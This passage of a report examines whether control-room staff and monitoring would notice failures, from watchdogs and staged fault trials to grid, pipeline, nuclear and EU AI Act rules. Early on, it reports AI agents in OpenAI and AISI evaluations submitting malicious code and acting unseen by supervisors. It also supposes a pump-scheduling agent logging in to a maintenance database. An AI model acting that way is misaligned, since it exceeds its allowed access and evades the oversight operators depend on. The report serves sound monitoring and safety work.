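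The response was fast, but the behaviour had begun on 25 July. AISI acknowledges that its general monitoring found the activity after the fact and that monitoring built for the evaluation could have flagged it sooner. A volunteer outside AISI, who maintained one of the targeted software projects, had already become suspicious and refused to approve an agent's malicious code.

#### How these settings differ from a control room

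These delays don't predict how long an operator would take to notice a faulty learning controller. AISI had no monitoring designed to follow its tests as they ran, whereas a control room always has somebody on duty. Both organisations had also deliberately switched off some safeguards to see what the models could do.

The agents also had far more freedom than a typical plant controller. A cooling controller can change a few dozen settings, and each change affects temperatures, flows and power use, which an operator can compare. The agents could use general-purpose computers and reach outside systems, so their supervisors were not watching much of what they did.

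A company that gives an AI agent access to both its control network and its office software would have the same problem. If an agent assigned to schedule pumps starts logging in to the maintenance database, every tank level may stay normal. The operator's screens would show nothing unusual, and only a separate record of the agent's connections and logins could reveal the behaviour. At OpenAI in July and at AISI, security tools that monitored the systems around the agents produced alerts about computer accounts and network traffic, which led staff to the agents.

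## How can a control room test whether it would notice, and what do the rules require?

Staff at OpenAI and AISI found the misbehaving agents because their security tools were working and somebody read the alerts. A company can check its monitoring equipment automatically, every few seconds if necessary, but it has to stage a failure to learn whether its staff would notice one. Binding rules mostly concern equipment, procedures and training, and few require proof that people notice failures.

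### Five checks on the equipment

| Check | Catches | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| Heartbeat and watchdog | An alarm program that has stopped or frozen, or a dead server | A running program with the wrong alarm limits |
| Test alarm through the whole chain | A break anywhere between the test signal and the operator's screen or horn | Faults in sensors and links that the test signal does not pass through, and anything that breaks after the test |
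| Second sensor of a different kind | A gauge that sticks or drifts | One cause that disables both sensors, such as a power failure |
| Mass or energy balance | Stuck gauges, leaks and faulty meters | Leaks smaller than the meters' error, and a controller that holds the wrong target |
| Procedure for calls that contradict the screen | Failures that no instrument has revealed | Trouble that nobody outside can see, and calls that go to someone else |

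#### Heartbeats and watchdogs

A heartbeat is a short message that a program sends at regular intervals while it is working. A watchdog raises an alarm when the messages stop. Suppose the water company's alarm program sends a heartbeat every 10 seconds and the network loses one message in 1,000. A watchdog that reacted to every missing message would raise eight or nine false alarms a day. One that waited for three missing messages in a row would take 30 seconds to react, but would raise a false alarm only about once in 300 years if the losses were independent. Real networks tend to lose several messages together, so an engineer should check the network's records before choosing how many missing messages trigger the alarm.

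The part of the program that processes alarms has to send the heartbeat. If another part sends it, the heartbeat can continue while the alarms are frozen, much as FirstEnergy's diagnostics in 2003 showed a frozen program as running. The watchdog should run on separate hardware with its own power supply and horn, so that it still works if the main server fails. The watchdog itself can also fail silently, so the operator's screen should show when it last received a heartbeat.

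#### Test alarms

Software can test the rest of the chain by raising the level of a fictitious tank past its alarm limit and checking that the alarm appears on the operator's screen. A broken chain goes undetected for an average of half an hour if the test runs hourly, or 12 hours if it runs daily.

Hourly tests would use up a sixth of the recommended 144 alarms a day if an operator had to acknowledge each one. Software can confirm most of the tests instead. The operator should still hear one test alarm per shift, because the software can't detect whether somebody has turned the speaker down.

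A fictitious tank can't reveal faults in the sensors on real tanks, so technicians have to test those sensors one by one. Testing can itself disable the equipment. The high-level switch at Buncefield had a test lever that a padlock was supposed to hold in its working position. The people who installed and operated the switch did not understand what the padlock was for, and they left the switch unable to work after a test.

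#### Second sensors and balances

With a float gauge beside the tank's pressure sensor, staff can detect a fault when the two disagree, though they need a third reading to tell which is wrong. Suppose each instrument has a 1 per cent chance of being stuck at any moment. If the failures are independent, both are stuck one time in 10,000. If one failure in ten affects both instruments, perhaps because they share a power supply, both are stuck about one time in 900. Instruments of different kinds, on separate power supplies, share fewer causes of failure.

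A mass balance holds at any tank level, so it can't show that a controller is keeping the tank at the wrong level. Software has to compare the controller's target with the target the company approved to detect this.

#### Calls from outside

An operator who checks a caller's report on the screen that the caller contradicts learns very little. A written procedure could require the operator to

1. write down the time, the place and what the caller saw,
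2. check the report with something that does not depend on the suspect system, such as another company's measurements or a technician on site,
3. treat the report as true if nobody has explained it within ten minutes, and
4. tell the supervisor at once if a second call comes from the same area.

The deadline will sometimes make staff shut down healthy equipment because a caller was mistaken, so a company should set it according to the harm a delay could do. The procedure also works only if the call reaches the control room. Residents near the Enbridge rupture phoned 911, so the fire brigade and the company's own call centre need the control room's number. A colleague can test the whole procedure by phoning in an invented report and timing the response.

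### Staged failures in a nuclear simulator

These checks can show that an alarm reaches the screen, but not that anyone would act on it. To test how staff respond, the nuclear industry uses integrated system validation, in which crews deal with simulated failures before a new or heavily modified control room goes into service. Pedro Trueba Alonso of the Spanish engineering company Tecnatom describes the method in a paper in the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's workshop proceedings, *Human Factors Validation of Nuclear Power Plant Control Room Designs and Modifications* (2017). He uses the definition from the US review guide NUREG-0711, which describes validation as performance-based tests of whether hardware, software and staff together meet the performance requirements and support safe operation.

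The testers choose scenarios that include the human actions most important to the plant's safety, according to its risk analysis. Observers know beforehand what will fail and what the crew should do. After each scenario, they write a log of who did what, when, from which display and with which procedure. They can calculate the crew's response time from this log. They also interview the crew and assess workload, teamwork and situation awareness.

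Trueba Alonso notes that the validation comes near the end of a project, when correcting a serious problem can be very costly and may delay the plant. A few observers with little time can't examine every display in detail, so he recommends smaller tests earlier in the design. He also thinks validation should cover more than changes to safety systems, because other changes can alter operators' work.

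Observers who know the script can record events efficiently, but they may also read an operator's ambiguous glance at a gauge as a sign that the operator has noticed the problem. Testers can prevent this by deciding beforehand what counts as noticing.

### A small fault-injection trial

A water company can run a simpler test by fault injection, which means introducing a fault deliberately to see who notices it. It should use a training simulator or a copy of its SCADA system, so that no real valve moves. A trial for the control room with thirty tanks might look like this:

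| Decision | Choice |
|---|---|
| Fault | One tank's level sensor sticks at 60 per cent while the tank fills by 1 percentage point a minute |
| Start of the clock | The moment the sensor sticks, according to the script |
| Noticing | The operator says, writes or phones that the reading is wrong |
| Deadline | 34 minutes, because the tank overflows after 40 and the diagnosis and valve take 6 |
| Other work | 29 healthy tanks, routine alarms and phone calls |
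| Sessions without a fault | Half of all sessions, in random order |
| Scoring | Two people score the recordings separately, without knowing which sessions contained a fault |

Each operator should face only one fault in the first round, since people who have just seen a failure are better at catching the next one. The sessions without a fault show how often operators report faults that aren't there.

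Suppose ten operators face the stuck sensor. Eight notice it after 4, 6, 7, 9, 11, 12, 18 and 26 minutes, and two have not noticed by the 34-minute deadline. The average for the eight is just under 12 minutes, which is misleadingly low because it leaves out the two worst results. Counting those two as 34 minutes each raises the average to about 16, and the true average would be higher. The company should therefore report the median for all ten, 11.5 minutes, and the two misses.

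### What ten successes prove

Had all ten operators noticed in time, the company might have concluded that its staff hardly ever miss a stuck sensor. Ten trials are far too few to support that. If the true miss rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no misses in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest miss rate still compatible with such a result, at 95 per cent confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5 per cent:

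p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

| Trials, all without a miss | The true miss rate could still be |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

Operators who miss one stuck sensor in four would still catch all ten in a ten-trial test about one time in 18. The 5 per cent bound requires 59 trials if operators miss none, and 93 if they miss one. With two misses in ten, as in the invented result above, the true miss rate could be as high as 51 per cent.

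Fifty-nine sessions of 45 minutes take about 44 hours, or about 88 hours with an equal number of fault-free sessions. A control room with twelve operators would need five rounds of testing, and by the second round most of the operators would be looking for stuck sensors.

Testing a few people many times doesn't solve the problem, because one person's results tend to be alike. Suppose six operators each face ten faults and miss none, and each operator's outcomes have a correlation of 0.2. The 60 sessions then provide about as much information as 21 independent ones, which puts the upper bound on the miss rate near 13 per cent instead of 5. The bound also applies only to the kinds of fault tested, so a trial that uses only stuck sensors provides no evidence about whether operators would notice a controller left in manual mode.

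Small trials are much better for exposing a bad display than for certifying a good one. If operators miss half the stuck sensors, ten trials will almost certainly include a miss. The chance of seeing at least one miss falls to 89 per cent if they miss one in five, and to 40 per cent if they miss one in twenty. A company can therefore start with ten trials, fix any problems they reveal and repeat them. Nuclear validation has the same shortage of crews, and the workshop organisers listed as an open question whether statistical inference is meaningful there.

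### People who expect a test

Operators who expect a staged fault look more often and need less evidence to report one. In the first section, an operator who acted on any gap above 4 points between the calculated and displayed levels caught 69 per cent of faults and raised false alarms in 2.3 per cent of checks on healthy tanks. During a test, the same operator might act on any gap above 2 points. This would raise the share of faults caught to 93 per cent and the false alarm rate to 16 per cent, without any improvement in the display or the operator's skill. A company that counted only the faults caught would think its staff miss 7 per cent of faults, when they miss 31 per cent on an ordinary night.

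The fault-free sessions help to expose this. If operators report far more trouble in them than they do at work, their detection rate in the trial is probably too high as well.

Unannounced tests during ordinary shifts come closer to real conditions. Airport security has long used them. Software inserts images of weapons into X-rays of real bags and records whether the screener reports them. A control room could similarly insert false readings for a tank that is out of service, where they can't lead an operator to disturb the supply. A supervisor must know about each test and be able to end it at once. If tests are frequent, an operator may dismiss a real fault as another test, so staff should treat every fault as real until the supervisor tells them otherwise.

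A company can measure detection delays from old maintenance records, without staging a fault. When a technician replaces a stuck sensor, the stored readings show when it stuck and the control-room log shows when somebody reported it. These delays are realistic because nobody was expecting a test. But the records omit faults that nobody found, so the real delays are probably longer.

### Power grids: the alarm monitor

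Two mandatory standards from NERC, the organisation that sets reliability rules for the North American grid, require control rooms to have an "alarm process monitor" that notifies operators when the alarm software has failed. *Real-time Reliability Monitoring and Analysis Capabilities* covers the companies that run transmission lines or balance supply and demand, and *Reliability Coordinator Real-time Reliability Monitoring and Analysis Capabilities* covers the coordinators that oversee whole regions.

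The standard for transmission companies has applied since 1 April 2018, according to NSUARB's *Mandatory Standards Subject to Enforcement* (2025), a list from Nova Scotia's regulator. The standard took effect more than 14 years after the 2003 blackout. The federal energy regulator FERC (2026) counts twelve coordinators in the United States and estimates that each spends 34 hours a year on paperwork for the standard for coordinators.

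The binding text does not require separate hardware. NERC's *Technical Rationale for Reliability Standard TOP-010-1(i)* (2020) gives heartbeat and watchdog monitors as examples, and explains that the drafters removed the word "independent" for clarity. The monitor may be an application within the same monitoring system, as long as it does not fail along with the alarm processor. A watchdog on the same server could keep running if the alarm program froze, but not if the server failed, so separate hardware is the safer way to comply.

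Companies must also assess the quality of their data and show operators the result. NERC suggests marking values that are out of range, entered by hand or overdue for an update. A stuck gauge that keeps sending the same value might pass all three checks.

A company can use operator logs, computer printouts or system specifications to prove that it has an alarm monitor. It does not have to show that the monitor has worked in a test, or that operators responded to it. For coordinators, lacking a monitor is a severe violation, and having one that gives no notification during a real failure is a violation one grade lower. A weak monitor may therefore go undiscovered until a real failure. A separate training standard, PER-005-2, requires companies to verify at least once that operators can carry out their listed tasks, but it does not require them to test this with a hidden failure.

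### Pipelines: routine checks and training

US pipeline companies have more detailed duties. The rule for pipelines that carry oil and other hazardous liquids appears in eCFR's *Control room management*, part of the online edition of federal regulations. Among other things, a company must

- compare SCADA displays with the equipment in the field whenever it adds or moves equipment,
- test any backup SCADA system every year,
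- list every month the safety-related measurements that staff have taken out of service, overridden for too long or stopped from raising alarms, and those that gave false alarms,
- check safety-related alarm limits every year, and
- review every year whether operators have enough time to analyse and respond to alarms.

The monthly list could expose an alarm that somebody silenced for maintenance and forgot. The rule also requires the company to define the operator's role when someone else detects a problem first, which could include the call procedure described earlier. The rule does not mention a watchdog for the alarm software. Inspections under this rule and its counterpart for gas pipelines began in August 2011, according to PHMSA (2018), the federal pipeline safety agency.

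Companies must train operators to recognise abnormal conditions, using a simulator or a tabletop exercise, where staff talk through a scenario. Since January 2018, they have also had to train control-room staff alongside the people those staff would work with in an emergency. This rule does not set a pass mark or require companies to record how long operators take to notice a fault. A separate federal rule on qualifications requires companies to evaluate whether staff can recognise abnormal conditions and react to them. That evaluation can include a written or oral exam, but an operator who can list the signs of a rupture in an exam may still mistake them for column separation on a night shift.

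### Nuclear plants: tests of the operators themselves

Rules for US nuclear plants come closest to demanding evidence that people notice failures. Reactor operators must pass an operating test to get a federal licence, and another every year to keep it. The test can include identifying alarms and other signals and taking the right action, and examiners can stage equipment failures on a simulator. Because the test covers a fixed list of skills and operators know they are being tested, their results probably overstate how well they would notice a silent failure on a quiet shift.

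NUREG-0700, the best-known document on control-room displays, is guidance for the regulator's reviewers. Revision 3, from 2020, gives them design guidelines for assessing displays, alarms and automation, but it has no legal force of its own. *Adaptive Automation* (O'Hara and Higgins, 2020), a report for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, opens with a notice that binding requirements appear only in laws, regulations, licences and orders. Integrated system validation also comes from guidance, and a company must carry it out only if its licence or design approval requires it. One lesson of Three Mile Island did become a regulation, which requires control rooms to have a direct indication of whether relief valves are open or closed.

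O'Hara and Higgins studied automation that takes over more of the work when operators are overloaded or perform poorly. The limited research they found suggested that this automation also helped operators recognise when it failed. They found few guidelines for designing or evaluating it. Such systems are harder to validate because the automation may do most of the work for one crew and very little for another in the same scenario.

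### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, the main European law on artificial intelligence, imposes its strictest duties on systems it classes as high-risk. Three articles bear directly on detection:

- Article 12 requires the system to record events automatically over its lifetime.
- Article 14 requires the provider, the company that develops the system or puts it on the market, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. They must be able to notice anomalies and unexpected performance, resist the temptation to trust the output too much, and stop the system.
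- Article 26 requires the deployer, the company that uses the system, to assign the oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. It must also monitor the system according to the provider's instructions and keep the logs for at least six months.

Article 14 is the part of the Act most relevant to whether anyone would notice unexpected behaviour, but it concerns what the design enables people to do. A provider could comply by supplying a clear display, a stop button and good instructions. The Act also requires tests of high-risk systems against metrics and thresholds set in advance, but it doesn't specify that the people who oversee the systems take part. Neither the provider nor the deployer has to measure how long people take to notice unexpected behaviour, or publish the result.

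None of these duties applies yet, because the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them. According to the law firm White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, systems for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include critical infrastructure, must comply from 2 December 2027. AI that serves as a safety component in products such as lifts has until 2 August 2028. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, by the law firm Cuatrecasas, confirms that the delay covers sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter, which contain all three articles.

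These duties may not apply to many learning controllers. For critical infrastructure, the Act covers safety components used in running digital infrastructure, road traffic and the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. A program that shuts a valve to prevent a flood would probably count, but one that schedules pumps to save electricity might not, even though its mistakes could empty a tank.

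### Voluntary guidance on AI in industrial control

CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) gives more specific advice for learning controllers. CISA is the US agency for infrastructure security, and "operational technology" means the computers that monitor and control physical equipment. Nine agencies from seven countries published the guidance on 3 December 2025, and they state that following it is voluntary.

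They advise caution with AI that controls equipment directly, because problems can escalate before operators become aware of them. Where AI changes the control logic, they recommend limits or independent sensor readings that bring a person into the decision. They consider that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in such plants. Several recommendations would also make faults easier to notice:

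- Log the AI's inputs and outputs, under an identity that staff can distinguish from those of people and other machines.
- Train staff to check the AI's output by other means, such as a vibration sensor, a voltage reading or their own senses.
- Set thresholds at which control goes back to conventional automation.
- Show the AI's performance on the operators' existing screens.

With a separate identity in the log, staff could tell at once whether an operator or the pump-scheduling agent had opened the maintenance database.

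CISA also advises companies to learn how often an AI system misses faults or gives false alarms, and to compare the number of false alarms with the number of true ones. The guidance recommends performance targets for the AI but doesn't recommend measuring how often operators miss the AI's mistakes or how long they take to notice them.
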